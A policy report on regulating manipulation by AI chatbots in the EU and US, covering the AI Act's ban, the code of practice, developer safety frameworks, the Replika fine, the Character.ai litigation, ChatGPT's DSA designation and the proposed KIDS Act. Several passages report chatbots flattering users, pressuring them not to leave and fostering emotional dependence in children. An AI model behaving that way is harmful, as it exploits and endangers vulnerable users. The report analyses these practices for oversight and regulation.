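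Some supervisory activity may be confidential. The Commission has opened channels for employees and users to report illegal conduct in confidence, so there may be complaints that are not publicly known. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments, but the bill that the government presented to the Danish parliament, the Folketinget, provided only for publishing selected decisions.

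The ban is also hard to apply because an authority has to establish a technique it covers, a distorted decision and significant harm, and officials usually choose the law that requires less proof. Supervisors may also disagree on what counts as harm. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's leaflet on the manipulation ban, *Forbudt brug af AI*, states that the harm must be serious either for the individual or because it affects many people, and the agency's leaflet on exploiting vulnerable people uses nearly the same words. But the Commission's guidelines always require significant harm to individuals.

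The difference could decide a case about small losses to many people, which the Danish wording seems to cover. A leaflet is a simplification with little legal weight, so it should not be read as a considered policy. But if an authority brought such a case, the courts would have to settle the question.

The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence about how common illegal manipulation is. Companies may be obeying the ban, they may be breaking it unnoticed, or most harmful influence may fall just outside it.

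### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also aims to prevent manipulation. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks that come from those models' capabilities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

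The details are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they meet the duty. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting can count, particularly in long conversations where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

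This definition partly fills a gap in the ban by covering hidden political persuasion even if no individual voter suffers significant harm. The code covers private harm less well. A companion app that makes a few thousand lonely people dependent on it isn't obviously targeting a large population, and a model that flatters people because they rated flattery highly may not be doing so strategically.

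The ban makes a practice illegal, whereas under the code a company decides how much risk is acceptable and stays below that level. For each of the four risks, the company defines tiers, usually by what a model can do, and explains what safeguards each tier requires. The code sets no limit on how persuasive a model may be, and a limit would be difficult to choose because a model's influence depends so much on how people use it.

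The code calls for evidence from up-to-date model evaluations, such as question sets, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, simulations and studies with human participants. These evaluations should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. Companies must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, continue to collect evidence after release, and generally involve independent outside evaluators. The companies report the results to the AI Office.

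Studies with people seem indispensable for assessing manipulation, because Google DeepMind's experiments showed that the number of manipulative tactics in a model's replies poorly predicts its effect on people. Even a good study will overestimate a model's influence if it ignores how rarely the subject comes up in ordinary use.

### How three developers treat the risk

Google DeepMind has the most explicit policy. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe, large-scale harm.

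The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level, although in the company's own experiments Gemini had persuaded many people to switch funds. These findings are compatible because moving imaginary money between funds is far less serious than severe harm on a large scale. Evidently, a model can be very persuasive and remain well below the company's threshold.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had made it one of four categories of serious risk, and OpenAI later rated GPT-4o "medium" in it. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political use and its investigations of influence campaigns. That is a reasonable way to handle customers who misuse a model, but it sets no threshold at which a model becomes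 too persuasive to release without further safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focused on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to make commitments about it. Its usage policy, however, forbids customers to use its models for manipulation or election interference.

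These documents don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic comply with the code. As signatories, both must give the AI Office a framework that covers manipulation, but they must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The public may therefore never learn what limit a company has set, which is unfortunate because the code lets each company choose its own.

### Replika: a data protection case

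The best-known European action against a companion app concerned personal data. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop using Italian users' data. The Garante was also worried about the app's influence, noting that it was meant to affect users' moods and could increase the risks for children and emotionally fragile people.

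In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million without having to prove any such effect. The fine was for failing to identify a valid legal basis for using people's data, giving them an inadequate privacy notice, and not checking users' ages despite claiming to exclude children. The evidence came mainly from the privacy policy and the app itself, which had asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. Luka later added an age check, but it was still deficient.

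Such a case is quick to prove but does not resolve the main concern, because Luka could correct every fault the Garante found and still design Replika to make users feel guilty for leaving.

### Companion apps in the United States

American cases have come closer to examining the design of companion apps. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company had designed a dangerously addictive product, failed to warn families about it and used deceptive practices. Her main evidence was her son's conversations with a chatbot that played his romantic partner.

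To win, she would have had to show that a defect or a failure to take care contributed to his death. She argued that the product worked partly through manipulation, but the law did not require her to prove that separately. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury weighed the evidence. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies the same month, relying partly on the state's consumer protection law.

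In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer regulator, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their AI companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The companies included Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they could produce the internal evidence that outside researchers lack.

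California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people in certain circumstances that they are talking to AI. California also requires a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. An earlier draft of the California law would have banned unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an app, but lawmakers removed that provision. The final law therefore relies heavily on telling users they are talking to AI. This did not reduce influence in the experiments that tested it, although those experiments did not cover children or long-term use.

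### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first AI chatbot to receive such a label. According to AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), the designation depended only on size, and OpenAI had reported more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission did not accuse the company of anything, so it did not have to prove manipulation.

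OpenAI has until the end of December, four months after the designation, to comply with additional duties. It must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, elections, fundamental rights and users' physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors will check its work, and approved researchers will be able to request data.

This may prove more useful against everyday influence than the manipulation ban, because the Commission can act against a poor risk assessment without showing that anyone's decision was distorted. The weak point is the word "search", since many of the conversations that could harm someone's mental health, such as those in which a person confides in ChatGPT, involve no search. OpenAI could argue that its duties don't cover these conversations, and the Commission would reply that the service is a single product.

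The Commission has already used the Digital Services Act against persuasive design. AFP reports that it told TikTok to change features it considered addictive or face a large fine. The legal question in that case is whether TikTok did enough about the risks of its design, so officials can rely on patterns of use across many people. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the platform's blue check mark, which misled users about whether X had verified an account. The Commission found this design deceptive and did not need to prove that it had caused anyone significant harm.

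### The KIDS Act and the problem of testing for dependence

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate the design of chatbots that minors can use. Its main provision, Article 14, would require companies to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The rule would cover general chatbots as well as companion apps, and would not require proof of a manipulative technique or of significant harm.

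By default, chatbots could not use what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Social networks and games could not switch a chatbot on automatically or display it prominently to minors. Companies would have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are very small, keep monitoring them afterwards.

The restriction on memory shows how hard it is to separate a harmful feature from a useful one. A companion chatbot that can refer back to yesterday's quarrel feels more like a friend and may be harder to give up. But if a child mentioned suicide yesterday, a chatbot with no record of it could miss a warning sign, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. To use that exception, a company must presumably store and analyse conversations that the rule is meant to stop the chatbot from using later.

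Predicting dependence before it happens is the more basic problem. Roeingh imagines an AI companion that remembers that a child was lonely, tells her it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but after several months she may turn to it instead of other people. The same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently.

An auditor could quickly test for some of the behaviour by having a simulated child say goodbye a few hundred times, much as researchers have done with simulated adults, and counting how often the app tried to stop the child from leaving. This would show that the app puts pressure on users, but not that the pressure makes children dependent. An app could also pass the test and still create dependence by being patient, affectionate and available at any hour.

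A better test would randomly assign users to a version of the app with or without a feature and follow them for months. If 1% of users became dependent without the feature and 2% with it, researchers would need about 2,300 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need an agreed measure that distinguishes dependence from enjoyment, and it would be hard to justify deliberately exposing children to the riskier version. Testing adults first would be more acceptable, but might miss the effects that matter most for fourteen-year-olds.

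Companies will therefore probably have to rely heavily on monitoring after launch. They can watch for warning signs such as late-night use or repeated failed attempts to stop, then remove a feature for some users and see whether the signs become less common among them. This experiment is easier to defend because it removes a suspected risk, but some children will have been harmed before the company learns anything.

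Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly mention training, although training can make a model agreeable and affectionate without anyone designing it to be. The words "system behaviors" may be broad enough to cover behavior that results from training. If so, a company would be responsible for what its chatbot does, however the chatbot learned to do it.

The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and it protects only minors. Adults would have to rely on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned reform of consumer law aimed at manipulative and addictive design. The Commission was due to propose the Act in the last quarter of 2026 but does not appear to have done so by 5 December. The leaked draft that would ban ten design practices by name is probably an early version of the Act.
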